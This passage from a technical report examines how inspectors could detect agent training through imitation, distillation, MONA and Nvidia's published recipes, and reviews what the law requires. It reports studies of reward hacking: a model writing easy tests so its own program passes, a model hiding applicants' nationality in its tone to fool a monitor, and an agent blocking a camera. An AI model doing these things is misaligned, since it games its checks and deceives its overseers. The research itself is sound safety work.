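|---|---|---|
| Groups actions by environment state | Strong evidence of agent training | Shows little |
| Resumes from an environment saved during an episode | Strong evidence | Shows little |
| Gives separate rewards or credit to several turns | Strong evidence of several turns | Shows little |
| Checks how a later tool call used an earlier result | Strong evidence | Shows little |
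| Scores the steps of a written solution | Weak evidence of either kind | Shows little |
| Rewards the format | Almost no evidence | Shows almost nothing |
| Gives every token the same credit | Almost no evidence | Depends on what replaces it |

There is good evidence that developers can do without the first four features. DeepSWE learned to repair software with a single advantage value per episode, and GRPO alone raised the score of Feng and colleagues' model on ALFWorld from 14.8 to 77.6 per cent. A developer who dropped GiGPO to avoid attention would have lost about 13 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop, but the agent would still have been much better than before training.

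Step rewards can even make an agent worse. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers on four types of task. Rewarding only the finished work raised its overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. They then added a reward for each turn, with a second model as judge. At first the agent used its tools better, but later it made redundant tool calls and reasoned for too long. Its step rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. With a fixed weight on the step rewards, it did worse than the outcome-only agent on three of the four types of task.

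The exception was the longest type, Fine Cut, in which the agent added sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average. The outcome-only agent scored 0.201, and the agent with fixed step rewards scored 0.239. A third agent, whose step rewards faded to zero partway through training, scored 0.293. Anyone who examined only the last part of the third agent's training would have found only an outcome reward.

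Hiding these features may therefore disadvantage developers more as tasks get longer. Chenchen Zhang conjectures that as episodes lengthen, assigning credit precisely becomes a better use of computing power than running extra attempts, but says that no paper has tested this systematically. Zhao and colleagues cite the opposite argument, that outcome rewards are enough even for long tasks if the agent explores widely. If Chenchen Zhang is right, the absence of turn-level credit would be somewhat better evidence against training on very long tasks, but still weak evidence about training on shorter ones.

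## Agents trained without a whole-episode reward

A developer can train a capable agent without rewarding it for a whole episode. One way is to have a stronger model attempt the tasks and train the new model to imitate the successful attempts. Another is to have a teacher model score every token the new model writes. A third is to reward each action separately, without counting later rewards towards earlier actions. In all three cases, an inspector searching the new model's training code would find no whole-trajectory outcome reward.

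### Copying the episodes that passed

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python projects, each with a working environment and tests. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks and kept 491 episodes that passed the tests, which averaged about 19 turns. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, to reproduce what the stronger models had written. Before fine-tuning, the model got stuck repeating one action in 29.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Afterwards it got stuck less often and solved almost three times as many.

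Jain and colleagues did the same with the R2E-Gym tasks and more episodes. A 14-billion-parameter model began to level off at about 800 episodes, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at 3,200. Copying the reasoning that Claude wrote before each action also helped. Without it, the larger model scored 30.4 per cent instead of 34.4 per cent.

In Together AI's much larger *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-480B made 258,134 attempts at about 51,000 tasks, with up to 100 steps per attempt. Of these attempts, 155,144 passed the tests. Generating the data cost about $130,000.

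| Source | Model that produced the episodes | Episodes copied | Model trained | SWE-bench Verified, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 59.4% |

DeepSWE started from the same Qwen3-32B and reached 42.2 per cent with a single attempt per problem, so CoderForge's imitation training produced the better agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because CoderForge also had about eleven times as many tasks, a different harness and a teacher fifteen times the size of the student. But it shows that a developer can train a good agent without whole-episode rewards.

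In pseudocode, imitation has two separate parts:

```
# Collecting the data
for each task:
    record = run_episode(task, teacher)
    if the tests pass:
        save record

# Training the new model
for each saved record:
    increase the sum of mask × log π(token | context)
```

The grader only selects which records to save. The new model never attempts the tasks during training, so it never receives a reward. Collecting the records and training on them can also happen months apart or at different companies. Together AI published its records, so another developer could train an agent on them without having an environment or a grader.

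An inspector who saw only the second part could still tell from the masks that the model had learned from multi-turn episodes, even though nothing in the code assigns a reward. The training code masks the tool output, as in reinforcement learning, so each mask has alternating blocks of ones and zeros. Together AI released its records with the masks already attached.

### When a model copies itself

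Fine-tuning a model on only its own successful episodes is almost the same as rewarding it for success. REINFORCE weights each attempt by its reward minus a baseline. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0, each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. This gives the same update as fine-tuning on the successes, so a developer who collects new episodes after each update is training with a whole-trajectory outcome reward. In practice, developers usually train for longer on each batch of episodes, and unlike GRPO, this method does not directly make failed attempts less likely.

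This plain version has worked poorly for software agents. Pan and colleagues found it ineffective with their general-purpose harness, OpenHands. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-72B to copy successful episodes from another model, Kimi-K2, after which it scored 43.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Training it to copy its own successful episodes then raised the score only to 44.0 per cent.

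The researchers raised the score much further, to 51.2 per cent, by helping the model with the tasks it had failed. An expert model compared each failed attempt with the correct fix and wrote a hint, usually a single sentence or phrase. The model in training tried again with the hint, and the researchers added its new successes to the training data. The tasks typically took nearly 100 turns, and the weights changed only through supervised fine-tuning. An inspector would therefore need to know which model produced the saved episodes. If it was an earlier version of the model in training, the test results may have worked much like a reward.

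### What the sellers of environments know

Records of environment purchases would not show whether a company used imitation or reinforcement learning. People interviewed by Barber and Denain said that laboratories also turn successful episodes from the environments they buy into training examples. When asked how much customers used its products for reinforcement learning and how much for "gold trajectories" (human-verified examples of success), one founder of an environment company replied, "I think that would be pretty hard to answer."

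Companies probably differ in how much they rely on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tended to prefer fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and examples are easy to add to existing training data. Fine-tuning also needs only one good episode for a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different results, so fine-tuning is more practical when good episodes are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. A rule aimed only at whole-episode rewards might miss many smaller developers.

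### A teacher in place of a grader

In imitation learning, the student is trained only on situations that its teacher got into. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it may have no example of how to recover, which matters in long episodes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and a teacher model score each token.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues used this method for one stage of training. The advantage of token yₜ is

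Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6. The advantage is log 3, or about +1.10, so the update makes the token more likely. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.30. When the two agree, it is zero. Averaged over all the tokens the student might write next, the advantage equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero only when their probabilities match.

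The formula uses only the two models' probabilities, so there is no task grader, reference answer or test. A wrong solution can receive positive advantages if the teacher was more likely than the model being trained to write the same words. The training code also drops a token if the software that generates text and the software that updates the weights disagree about its probability by more than a factor of two, but this checks numerical accuracy, not whether the answer is right.

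The method trains a model quickly because every token gets its own signal. In mathematics, distillation raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 89.9 to 92.0 per cent within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. On a test of difficult chat requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of training with a reward model raised it only to 80.7. These are not agent benchmarks, so the results are indirect evidence about agents, but the formula applies equally well to a long episode if a mask excludes the tool output.

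Rewards had already shaped some of the teachers. Yang and colleagues used three earlier versions of their own model as teachers, one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks that included about 30 per cent tool use in a simulated workplace. The student learned to resemble that version without needing its graders. A later stage of the student's training also used tests to reward repository repair. Only the distillation stage lacks a task grader, so someone inspecting that stage alone would find no reward function.

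### Long episodes with short-sighted training

Imitation and distillation train the new model without a grader. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Google DeepMind method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which keeps rewards and multi-step episodes but limits how many earlier steps each reward can affect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on its own reward plus all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA trains action aᵢ only on

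rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or a model and may think as far ahead as it likes, but it must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards. In their blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, call these two sources of planning "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". MONA removes the first and keeps the second.

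The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps to work. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but did not check whether they covered the problem. Gemini could therefore write very easy tests and then pass them with a poor program.

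The reward for tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose a demanding set of tests and an easy set are both fully valid and correct, and the model's program passes 60 per cent of the demanding tests and all of the easy ones:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary RL | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
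|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model a reason to prefer easy tests, and MONA does not. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only the one trained the ordinary way learned to rely on them. It earned more of the measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

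In a second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still scored nearly perfectly, because it had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. The MONA model reached about 70 per cent, roughly the best possible score without using nationality.

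Both experiments used the same two-step episodes and the same rewards for the two methods. The difference was whether the second reward counted towards the first action. In pseudocode:

```
function credit(rewards, i, horizon):
    return sum of rewards[i] to rewards[i + horizon − 1]
```

This is MONA's rule when the optimization horizon is 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting when the optimization horizon is as long as the episode. The episode length is the same in both cases. An inspector could not tell a model that learned to deceive its monitor from one that did not by reading the grader and counting the turns.

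### A camera and two boxes

The two-step experiments can't show what happens at intermediate horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a simple simulated grid. An agent has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and then score with both.

As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, the agent went from doing the task properly to blocking the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's approval, an agent with a very short horizon did the task less reliably, and a somewhat longer horizon restored its performance without leading it to block the camera. The best horizon therefore depended on the quality of the approval, which would make it hard for a regulator to choose one horizon for every system.

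In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) later checked the result for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5 per cent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA. This is only a partial replication because Heath took these numbers from data the original team released.

Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the result is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, though it suggests that building a useful one is difficult.

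In Heath's code, an inspector would also find the optimization horizon in the training software. After the agent plays a full episode, the software cuts the record into shorter pieces and computes the update as if each piece were its own episode. The discount factor is 1, so an inspector who read only that setting would conclude that every reward is credited in full to all earlier actions, back to the first. With a horizon of 1, however, a reward isn't credited to any earlier action. DeepSWE's unused discount setting could lead an inspector to the opposite mistake.

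### The safety argument and its costs

The argument for MONA assumes that a single action is easier to judge than a long plan and that cheating within one action is usually less dangerous. An agent following a long plan can tamper with the checks on its own later steps or reach situations that no overseer has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the episode. MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the overseer's opinion of that action. MONA addresses much the same worry as the *Science* proposal by Cohen and colleagues.

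MONA makes agents safer, but it also makes some good strategies harder to learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can't reliably judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can still notice and correct reward hacking in them.

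MONA also does not address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The proof concerns what training encourages, which may differ from the goals the model ends up with. Farquhar and colleagues take seriously the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model might form long-term plans while reasoning, even if no reward taught it to. It could then choose an action now that commits it to a plan later.

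MONA's protection can fail when approval depends on an action's results. One version of the loan task based approval for the rewritten application on the decision that a second, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to write in a tone that influenced this decision, and nationality became a factor again. In the extreme case, an overseer could run the whole episode, observe the final reward and report it as approval. MONA would then be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning, despite its nominal horizon of 1.

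### Which horizon a rule should count

The training methods described so far give very different results depending on which horizon an inspector measures:

| Training | Turns in an episode | How far ahead the training signal for an action or token reaches |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | One | To the end of the response |
| DeepSWE | Many | To the end of the episode |
| Imitation of recorded episodes | Many, in the records | The token itself |
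| On-policy distillation | One or many | The token itself |
| MONA | Two in the language-model tasks, up to 50 in the grid | The action itself |

A rule based on the episode horizon would cover DeepSWE and MONA, and it would also cover imitation if it included the turns in recorded episodes. That would fit Aguirre's definition of a passive system, which depends on what the system can do, because all of these methods can produce a model that carries out long tasks. But the rule would treat MONA the same as the training that taught a model to hide nationality from its monitor. Developers would have no legal reason to choose MONA, which is safer but already performs worse.

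Counting the optimization horizon is closer to Cohen and colleagues' concern, and it would permit MONA. But it would also permit imitation and distillation, where each token's training signal comes only from that token. A developer could train one agent with whole-episode rewards, train a second to copy it, and submit only the second for inspection. The *Science* proposal's suggested exemption for systems that purely imitate people would not cover the second agent, because it imitates a long-horizon agent.

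A short optimization horizon can also hide long-term planning within a single run. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner that maximizes only immediate approval will end up with the best long-term strategy if the approval equals the reward that the best possible agent could expect from each state onwards. PPO's critic is meant to estimate something similar. Setting λ to zero in MPO, the turn-by-turn method described earlier, would train each turn only on the immediate change in the critic's prediction. The horizon would look like one turn, but the critic's predictions would contain information about how whole episodes had ended. An inspector would therefore have to find out how the developer produced the approval as well as how many turns it covered.

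The number of turns is easier to check than the optimization horizon, so it would probably work best for deciding which runs need examination. A developer could then earn an exemption by showing that the horizon was short, that no approval depended on later outcomes, and that no teacher or source of recorded episodes had trained on long-horizon rewards. The last condition would be the hardest to check for a model trained on downloaded episodes, because any relevant reward code would belong to another company.

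## A complete published recipe, and what closed developers disclose

Developers usually combine several of these training methods in one model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, from March 2026, is a good test for an inspector because Yang and colleagues published its training stages in order, with most of their settings. After fine-tuning on examples, the model went through eight more stages. The researchers chose the order mainly so that training on one kind of task wouldn't undo what the model had learned from another.

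### Eight stages in order

| Stage | What determines the reward | Attempts | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | A program checks rules, such as a 200-word limit | 368,640 | Single-answer |
| Multi-domain | An answer key, a required format or the final state of some databases | 143,360 | Mixed |
| Distillation | Teacher models' probabilities for each token | 26,624 | Neither |
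| Human preferences | A model compares pairs of responses | 51,200 | Neither |
| Long context | A model judges an answer about several documents | 61,440 | Single-answer |
| Contest code | Tests run on the finished program | 45,056 | Single-answer |
| Agentless repair | A model judges a patch written in one response | 81,920 to 102,400 | Single-answer, loosely |
| Repository repair | Tests run after an episode of up to 200 turns | Not published | Whole-trajectory |

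The total number of attempts is the number of steps times the attempts in each step. Instruction following, for example, had 180 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 128 prompts.

Some of the single-response stages could look like agent training to an inspector. Each long-context question draws on at least five documents, as a search agent's task might, but the prompt already contains them all. In the preference stage, a prompt can include a long conversation, but the model writes only the next reply. The contest-code stage took about seven minutes per step to run 2,048 programs on 384 processor cores, but none of the programs' output went back to the model.

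The last stage is easy to recognise as agent training because an agent repairs repositories in OpenHands, the harness that Nvidia also used for Nemotron 3 Super. In each training step, the agent makes 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks. But Yang and colleagues don't give the number of steps, so even with this unusually open recipe, an inspector couldn't work out how much of the training was agent training.

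### A stage that is 30 per cent tool calling

The multi-domain stage doesn't fit a yes-or-no classification. About 55 per cent of it was multiple-choice science questions, 30 per cent was tool calling and 15 per cent was structured output. All three came from the training data for an earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). In the structured-output tasks, the model summarises a document in a prescribed data format and earns the reward if the format is exactly right, regardless of the summary's content.

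The tool-calling tasks take place in a simulated office with databases for email, calendars, projects, customers and web analytics. Nvidia's *About Workplace Assistant* gives the example of reassigning one employee's sales leads to another. The model looks up both employees' email addresses, searches for the leads, finds three and updates each one. That takes six calls, and the limit is six tool-calling steps. The grader reduces to this:

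```
function grade_workplace(calls, reference_calls):
    actual = run calls on fresh databases
    expected = run reference_calls on fresh databases
    if all five databases match:
        return 1
    return 0
```

This is a whole-trajectory outcome reward, but the same grader could score a list of calls that a model wrote in one response. The evidence of an episode is in a separate function that executes each call as the model makes it and returns the result or an error message. The tasks vary in how much they need an episode. In the sales example, the model has to search to get the customers' identification numbers. Another sample task, sending an email with a given address, subject and text, takes one call.

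Yang and colleagues trained on the three kinds of task together because they took similar time to generate and check, and because combining them didn't harm the model's benchmark performance. The boundaries between stages therefore reflect time and convenience, so an inspector can't assume that each stage contains only one kind of training.

A rule that counted any stage with multi-turn episodes as agent training would include this stage, even if tool calling made up only 1 per cent of it. A majority rule would classify it as single-answer training, because multiple-choice questions and structured output together made up about 70 per cent of it. Both labels leave out the fact that, in a typical step, about 38 of the 128 prompts started tool-using episodes and all 128 contributed to the same update. An inspector could describe the stage more accurately by classifying each prompt. This should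 be practical, since the software has to select a grader for each one.

### Shares and totals

Classifying prompts still leaves the question of what to add up. Suppose the final stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 ran for 50 steps, which would make 51,200 repair episodes, and agentless repair ran for 45. The multi-domain stage had about 43,000 tool-calling episodes. The share of the training in multi-turn environments would then depend heavily on the measure:

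| Measure | Share in multi-turn environments |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 11% |
| Tokens, if every attempt reached its length limit | 26% |
| Turns, if every episode reached its turn limit | 93% |

The last two figures are based on limits, and real episodes are usually shorter. Even so, a regulator who set a threshold of 20 per cent without naming the measure would leave the result open to dispute. Tokens are probably the best of the three measures for roughly estimating how much computing was used, although they leave out the time spent running tools and tests.

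Any share is also easy to dilute. In this example, a developer could reduce the share of attempts from 11 to 1 per cent by adding about 8.6 million mathematics questions, and the model would still have practised on the same 94,000 episodes. That number is not trivial, since DeepSWE's 19-point gain in repairing software took only about 100,000 episodes. A limit on the total number of episodes or turns would prevent this dilution.

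Counting only rewarded episodes would still leave out what the model learned by imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 822,000 examples of conversational tool use, 490,000 of terminal work and 125,000 of agents working on software. That is about 1.4 million recorded examples, more than 30 times the number of tool-calling episodes in the multi-domain stage. An inspector should therefore count recorded and rewarded episodes separately.

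### Specialist teachers in Nemotron 3.5 Super

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), Nvidia's next large recipe, describes a model that first had 120 steps of general reinforcement learning, including some tool use, such as searching companies' financial filings. Nvidia then trained copies of it as specialists. It trained one of these, the agentic teacher, only on complete episodes of terminal, software and search work, with a limit of two hours per attempt.

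Nvidia used no single-step environments for the new agentic teacher. This was a change from *Nemotron 3 Super*, in which Nvidia used a method called PivotRL for much of the agent training. PivotRL takes recorded sessions from an expert model and selects turns where the model in training is uncertain about the next action. It then rewards the model for choosing an action similar to the expert's. The reward covers only that turn, although the prompt contains part of a long episode.

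Nvidia then distilled the specialists into the model it released. In the first of two rounds, the agentic teacher handled 35 per cent of the prompts, so it scored about 5,400 of the student's responses over 30 steps of 512 prompts each. Like the distillation stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, this stage has no task grader. Nvidia openly trained one agent with whole-episode rewards and had a second learn from it, as an ordinary way to combine skills. An inspector would therefore have to ask for each teacher's training code as well as the student's.

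### Expert-built tasks, one dataset at a time

Recipes with many stages make it hard to tell which training produced which ability. Mehta and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* by training the finished Nvidia model separately on each of five datasets. They work at Surge AI, which built the datasets. Each run trained a small set of added weights and used no imitation or distillation.

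| Dataset | Turn limit | What the grader checks | A benchmark result, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 250 | Hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro V2: 86.9% to 92.1% |
| Complex instructions | 1 | The response, against a rubric | MultiChallenge: 58.3% to 66.6% |
| Tool use in a simulated company | 200 | The company's final data and the agent's reply | AutomationBench: 14.8% to 27.5% |
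| Professional charts | 50 | The final answer | Chartography: 39.4% to 50.6% |
| Business documents | 20 | The answer, against a rubric | GDP.pdf: 10.4% to 24.2% |

The runs on instructions and documents used the same reward formula,

R = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5,

where c is the share of the rubric's criteria that the model met, and a is 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. Meeting nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6, and meeting all ten earns 1. The formula is the same whether the model has one turn or twenty, so it can't tell an inspector which kind of training took place.

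In the chart training, the model mostly learned to use its tools better, for instance by measuring the marks on a chart with code instead of judging them by eye. The simple grader is misleading here because it only marked an answer right or wrong, which suggests training in reading charts. The model could also run Python and enlarge parts of the image. Its score on Chartography rose by 11.2 points with these tools and by only 0.2 points without them.

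Training on one kind of task sometimes improved performance on another. Training on complex instructions, all of them single-turn, improved performance on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of conversations with several turns. Mehta and Chen found that the model had become better at remembering what the user said earlier. Training on documents also raised the model's score by 8 points on AutomationBench, which involves operating business software through tools the model had never practised with.

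Document training brought a gain, but it also raised the share of AutomationBench tasks in which the model broke at least one rule, from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent. The share fell from 37.3 to 32.5 per cent after the tool-use training, which penalised forbidden changes. One task was to send account statements to clients with outstanding balances, and a message in the inbox set a minimum balance. The original model never opened the inbox and sent a statement it shouldn't have, while the model trained on tool use read the message first. Restricting agent training could therefore leave developers with models that are still fairly capable of acting but have had less practice in respecting limits.

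Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results, and it built four of the twelve main benchmarks. AutomationBench and MultiChallenge came from other groups, which makes the carry-over more convincing. Coding improved less consistently, with no clear change on SWE-bench Verified.

The tool-use run also showed a clear sign of agent training outside its grader. Partway through training, the software began to penalise turns that ignored a notice that the context was filling up and the model should finish, a rule that would have no use in single-answer training.

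### What closed developers disclose

The companies with the strongest models publish much less about how they train them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, whereas Yang and colleagues used about eight pages and three tables of settings to describe their stages of reinforcement learning and distillation. The card's chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning runs from page 43 to page 70. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has a section on data and training, and many more on capabilities and safeguards.

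OpenAI's other statements about Astra's training are suggestive but general. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, presents the model as the best at operating a computer, and says the company's alignment work extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company on "targeted training for professional environments". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

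These statements make agent training likely, but they don't establish how OpenAI did it. "Training for professional environments" could mean rewarded episodes, imitation of recorded ones, or both. Models that supervise training might be graders, teachers, or monitors that look for cheating. The statements also don't give a turn limit or the proportion of training spent on episodes.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similarly broad terms. Anthropic listed reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback among its methods in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind mentioned reinforcement learning that can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month. "Multi-step" here could refer to a long mathematical answer or to an episode with tools. Both companies have since released newer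 models.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires developers to routinely hand over grader code. The EU AI Act comes closest. Under its Annex XI, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. The Act's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this information, where developers give a general description of the main stages of training. A developer could probably complete it by writing that the model underwent reinforcement learning on coding and tool-use tasks, without attaching a grader or stating a turn limit.

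Article 92 of the Act goes further. To evaluate a model, the European Commission may request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", if a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. This might cover grader code, but the wording concerns access to the model, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover the software that trained it.

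The American state laws focus on managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't require them to describe how they trained the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers.

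Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might have reason to examine graders if a developer made promises about training methods in its safety framework. But an audit requirement doesn't oblige anyone to classify training as single-answer or whole-trajectory, and without such promises, the auditor might have little reason to look at the graders.

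### Matching the recipe to the run

Even with full access to the code, an inspector would have to confirm that it produced the model. Descriptions can be wrong without any intent to deceive. Yang and colleagues give a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for distillation in their text but 3 × 10⁻⁶ in their table of settings. They also write that the preference and long-context stages did not filter out overlong responses, but their table indicates that they did. This matters because such a filter can change which attempts count, as DeepSWE's training showed.

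In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect larger discrepancies. Chips used for training would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could then repeat selected parts of the training and check the results against the fingerprints.

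The inspector would need to repeat only some of the updates. Suppose a run had 500 updates, and the developer secretly used a different grader for 50 of them. If the inspector repeated 20 updates chosen at random, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 12 per cent. Repeating 40 would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than training on fixed text because the model generates its own data. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, the software could update the weights during an episode, so different versions of the model might have written different parts of it. Rerunning the episode would probably not reproduce it.

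An inspector could avoid this by asking the developer to save the episodes, rewards and masks. The inspector could then run the declared grader on the saved episodes to see whether it gives the recorded rewards. This works if the grader is a program, but a model acting as judge might give a different verdict the second time. Next, the inspector could repeat the update from the same records to see whether those rewards produced the next version of the weights. For a distilled model such as Nemotron 3.5 Super, the inspector would also need the teachers' weights, and would have to repeat the process for each teacher to see whether that teacher was trained with whole-episode rewards.
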